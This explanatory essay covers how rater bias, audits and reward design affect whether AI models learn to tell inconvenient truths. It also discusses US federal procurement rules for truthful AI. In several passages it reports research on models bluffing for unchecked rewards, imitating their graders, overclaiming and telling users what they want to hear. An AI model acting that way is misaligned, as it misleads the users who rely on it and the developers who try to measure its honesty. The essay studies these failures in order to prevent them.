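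Less deliberate gaps have the same effect. People who dislike a truth may avoid writing about it, so a model trained on their writing may lack the same knowledge. In the earlier example, half of the 400 rejected answers were true. If the model now recognises only half of those true answers, but still treats only 20 of the false ones as true, it picks out 120 answers. Of these, 83% are true, so they are still worth checking. But the model also rejects the other 280, and 100 of those are true. Its agreement with a rejection is then poor evidence that the answer was wrong, because it can make the same mistake as the founders.

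Some facts aren't in the training text. The founder's lease is a private contract, and if the model has seen just one month's accounts, even a direct translator could report only an estimate of how often companies like hers lease such equipment.

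## How much a small amount of ground truth can settle

A developer who can't use the model to find out who owns the equipment can still ask founders for their contracts. Checking every answer this way would cost too much, but checking a few hundred is feasible and shows how often raters accept true answers and how often they accept false ones.

### What an audit reveals

Suppose an audit finds that raters accept 75% of true answers and 10% of false ones. If π is the share of all answers that are true, the overall approval rate must be

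approval = 0.75π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.65π

If raters approve of 62% of all answers, π is 0.52/0.65, or 80%. More generally, when raters accept a share *u* of true answers and *v* of false ones,

π = (approval − *v*) / (*u* − *v*)

In the same figures, 800 of 1,000 answers are true, and raters reject 200 of them. Raters also reject 180 of the 200 false answers, so 200 of the 380 rejected answers, or 53%, are true. In the earlier example of 60% approval, the verdicts alone were consistent with any accuracy from 60% to 100%.

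An audit of 200 true and 200 false answers would usually put the accuracy estimate within 8 percentage points of the right figure. Checking 400 random answers and counting the true ones would usually put it within about 4 points. The advantage of the audit is that it also measures the raters' error rates, which the developer can use again. If approval falls to 49% next month and those rates haven't changed, the formula gives an accuracy of 60% without any new checks.

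The audit corrects the totals, but it doesn't show which of the remaining rejected answers are true. Outside the audited sample, each rejected answer has the same 53% chance of being true, so restoring them all would restore 180 false answers along with the 200 true ones. More raters would help if they erred independently. By Bayes' rule, an answer that three such raters reject has an 8% chance of being true. If the three share a wish and always vote alike, the chance is still 53%.

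### When inconvenient answers need their own error rates

Statisticians call verdicts that are sometimes wrong noisy labels, and have a standard way to correct for them. If raters accept true answers at rate *u* and false ones at rate *v*, the developer scores each acceptance as (1 − *v*)/(*u* − *v*) and each rejection as −*v*/(*u* − *v*), which here gives 1.38 and −0.15. True answers then average 1 and false ones 0. But using the same two rates for every answer rescales all the scores in the same way, so the answers stay in the same order. Training on the corrected scores would favour the same answers as before, only more strongly.

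The correction can help inconvenient truths only if inconvenient answers have their own error rates. The table splits the same 1,000 answers into two groups.

| | Welcome | Inconvenient | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 540 of 600 (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| False answers accepted | 15 of 100 (15%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Overall approval | 79% | 22% | 62% |
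| Accuracy implied by the pooled rates | 107% | 18% | 80% |
| Actual accuracy | 86% | 67% | 80% |

The pooled rates give the right total but badly wrong figures for both groups. A developer who used them would conclude that most inconvenient answers are false, when two thirds are true, though the impossible 107% would at least show that something was wrong. With separate rates, an accepted inconvenient answer scores 3.8 and an accepted welcome one 1.13, which makes up for how rarely raters accept inconvenient answers. However, a few acceptances then carry a lot of weight, and someone has to decide which answers count as inconvenient.

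Even the total is wrong if the mix changes. Suppose a recession doubles the number of inconvenient truths from 200 to 400 while the model stays 80% accurate. Approval falls to 50%, and accuracy estimated from the pooled rates falls to 62%. Developers therefore need separate rates whenever raters treat the two groups differently and the proportions of those groups in the audited answers differ from those in the rest.

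Pooled rates can also hide training that favours false answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a result by Rad and colleagues that learning from a noisy checker reverses exactly when the checker accepts false answers more often than true ones. The raters in the table accept 30% of inconvenient truths and 15% of welcome falsehoods, so training would still favour a true "nine months" over a false "eighteen months". If they accepted 40% of welcome falsehoods, training would favour the false answer, even though they accept true answers far more often overall.

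### Estimating error rates without an audit

Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates without ground truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records, where several observers may record different answers for the same patient. The algorithm starts with a guess about which answers are true, such as the majority's. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

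This can work with three raters because their verdicts give as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. If each rater accepts or rejects each answer, there are eight possible patterns of verdicts, and their frequencies give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are two error rates per rater and the share of answers that are true. Two raters give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

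The method is consistent with the argument that approval alone can't identify the truth, because it adds two assumptions. The first is that raters do better than chance. Without it, swapping "true" and "false" would fit the data equally well. The second is that, once the truth of an answer is fixed, one rater's error doesn't make another's more likely. Founders who share a wish violate the second assumption. If three of them accept every welcome answer and reject every inconvenient one, they never disagree, and the algorithm estimates that all three are perfectly accurate, a mistake that auditing a few answers would reveal.

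Later versions make weaker assumptions. *Deep Learning from Crowds* describes one from 2009 that also estimates how difficult each item is. This accounts for items such as blurry images, which make raters less accurate in general, but an inconvenient answer pushes raters towards rejection in particular.

### Questions that nobody can check

The audited error rates apply to answers that nobody can check only if raters treat checkable and uncheckable questions alike.

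There are good reasons to doubt this. A founder gains little by denying something a contract will soon settle, but she can more easily deny that customers won't want her product. Inconvenient truths may also be more common where checking is slow or contested, because people tend to stop disputing a fact once anyone can look it up. Spirituality and relationships, where Anthropic's classifier found the most sycophancy, fit this pattern, although the classifier measured the model's behaviour, not the raters'.

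Suppose that on uncheckable questions raters accept only 50% of true answers, and still accept 10% of false ones. If 80% of the answers are true, raters will approve 42% of them. A developer who applies the audited rates of 75% and 10% will calculate an accuracy of 49%, and will have no way to detect the mistake from the verdicts alone. The developer will then decide that the model is poor at hard questions, and perhaps train it to give different answers.

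Comparing founders' early verdicts with the bank balance nine months later would test part of the assumption, by showing how raters treat questions that are slow to check. It can't test the assumption for questions that stay contested.

### Whether honesty spreads from checkable answers

Training a model on answers developers can verify doesn't guarantee that it will be honest about the rest, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, developers can grade a model's answers about temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but nobody measured the sunshine. A model that gives its best guess about the sunshine earns the same reward as one that imitates its graders.

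The diamond-in-the-vault argument has a formal version, a theorem that no training strategy relying only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often training goes wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that use the model's internals. Those methods have had mixed results when trained on easy labels. The probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on number comparisons failed on political claims, though in a larger model it ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87% of the time.

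Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when a checker can verify only one of two possible answers. Their model reads a short program and answers either "buggy", with an input on which the program fails, or "correct". Running the program confirms a good counterexample, but tests can't confirm that a program has no bugs. The reward pays *b* for "correct" without checking, and *r* for a counterexample that works. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays *b*. A model whose counterexamples work with probability *p* earns *pr* on average by trying to find one, so training should preserve honesty if

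*pr*/*b* > 1

They tested this rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, in small models. No run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsed. In runs below it, honesty collapsed unless practice raised *p* quickly enough, which happened only close to the threshold. In a control version, rewards were random but had the same average as the checker's rewards at the start, and no run that began below the threshold recovered. Making the reward for "buggy" much larger caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

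The founder's case has the same structure if a developer combines checks with thumbs-up reactions. The developer can check a warning that cites the lease payments, while "eighteen months" may get a thumbs-up without any check. If the reassurance gets a reward of 1 every time and the model can support its warnings 60% of the time, a supported warning needs a reward above 1.67 for warnings to do better on average. Founders who bought their equipment make the problem worse, because "eighteen months" is right for them and each reward for it makes the model more likely to say it to founders who didn't. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this effect as an early dip in honesty, even in runs that later recovered.

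Evidence from ordinary training on checkable tasks is mixed, and most of it concerns invented facts rather than inconvenient ones. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found many more false answers on three tests after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced factual errors when it followed training on example answers, and that either step alone could increase them. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another team that saw increases even with both steps.

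There is more agreement that such training makes models less willing to admit ignorance. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), DeepSeek's R1 declined to answer far less often than the earlier V3, but was only modestly accurate on the extra questions it attempted. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite a 2025 study in which adding unanswerable problems to training and rewarding models for declining them restored the lost caution.

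More capable models aren't reliably more honest. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' real requests, flagged overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 was flagged in 32.6%, while a GPT-5.6 model with almost the same overall score was flagged in 9.7%. The benchmark can't show which training choices caused the difference, but the spread suggests that developers have to train for honesty directly.

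As with the audit, researchers can score tests of whether honesty carries over to new questions only if they know the answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains models on five collections of factual questions and tests them on five others, which also have known answers.

### Who certifies the ground truth

An auditor can share the raters' wishes. Suppose raters rejected 200 true answers out of the 1,000, and the auditor wrongly marks half of those 200 as false. The auditor then reports that 70% of all the answers are true instead of 80%, and that 26% of the rejected ones are true instead of 53%. These wrong figures still satisfy the formula, so only a second check against the contracts would reveal the error.

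Training on apparently uncontroversial facts can have political effects. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. The models strongly favoured left-leaning statements on labour unions but favoured right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty.

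Fulay and colleagues removed the little political content they found in the training data, and the models still leaned left. Differences in wording seemed to explain the lean for only one of the four datasets. The truth labels may have had a hidden slant, or the models may have learned from their original training text to associate accuracy with one side. Some left-leaning statements may also have been better supported, but many of the pairs expressed values, so facts alone could not settle which statement deserved the higher score. The models were small even for 2024, and another model had written the political statements.

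Canavan and colleagues' PolitiFact test avoids part of this difficulty, because most of their methods tracked political leaning even though leaning was unrelated to accuracy. A political lean in a "truthful" model can therefore come from confusing leaning with accuracy, though the test doesn't prove that this happened in the 2024 experiment.

### Truth as a condition of government contracts

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), took effect in July 2025. It requires the models that the US government buys to be truthful when users ask for facts, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to avoid favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A later memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), explains how agencies should apply the order. It gave them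 until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it expires in December 2027 unless the White House extends it. Vendors must provide a way for users to report violations and supply documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and tests. The memo contains no test of whether an answer is true.

The order remains in force, but agencies have applied it differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, dropped most of the order's language after companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to its draft. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause, mandatory from October 19, calls for "reasonable efforts" by vendors to make models accurate and objective. The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for truthfulness and "unsolicited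 ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon stayed closer to the order's language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's October 20 memo calls compliance mandatory and provides contract templates.

Official standards could help by giving developers a reason to value accuracy when users would rather hear something else. A large customer that tests for truthfulness offsets some of the reward for flattery. Many useful facts are also easy to certify. One of the order's examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, an error anyone can confirm. Governments already publish statistics that researchers treat as ground truth, such as the murder rates in Thaler's experiment. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok, who campaigns for stricter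 AI rules, welcomes the principles. Her main complaint is that vendors evaluate their own models, which she wants independent evaluators to do.

The opposing argument is that officials have preferences too. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts whose use counts as DEI. Whether employers discriminate without intending to is partly a question of fact, but the order treats one possible answer as ideology before anyone has looked at the evidence. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but warns that "ideological" could come to mean whatever officials have decided to exclude. A specialist in procurement law calls the order's requirement unworkable in the same article. Hickok adds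 that enforcement looks selective, since agencies kept expanding their use of Grok after a coalition including her organisation sent the White House examples of Grok's conspiratorial claims.

Which side is right depends on the question. If an official certifies that a company leased its equipment, anyone with the lease can check, so a false certificate is risky. An official who certifies that an answer is free of ideology is giving a verdict much like a rater's, except that a contract depends on it. Developers already know that a model can learn to repeat an official account from such verdicts, because the censored Chinese models did.

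The law firm Alston & Bird noted that an earlier draft of the GSA clause let the government use undisclosed benchmarks. Secrecy stops vendors from training a model to pass the test, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors in the answer key. The government could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and outside review by publishing each set of questions and answers after using it and writing new ones for the next test.
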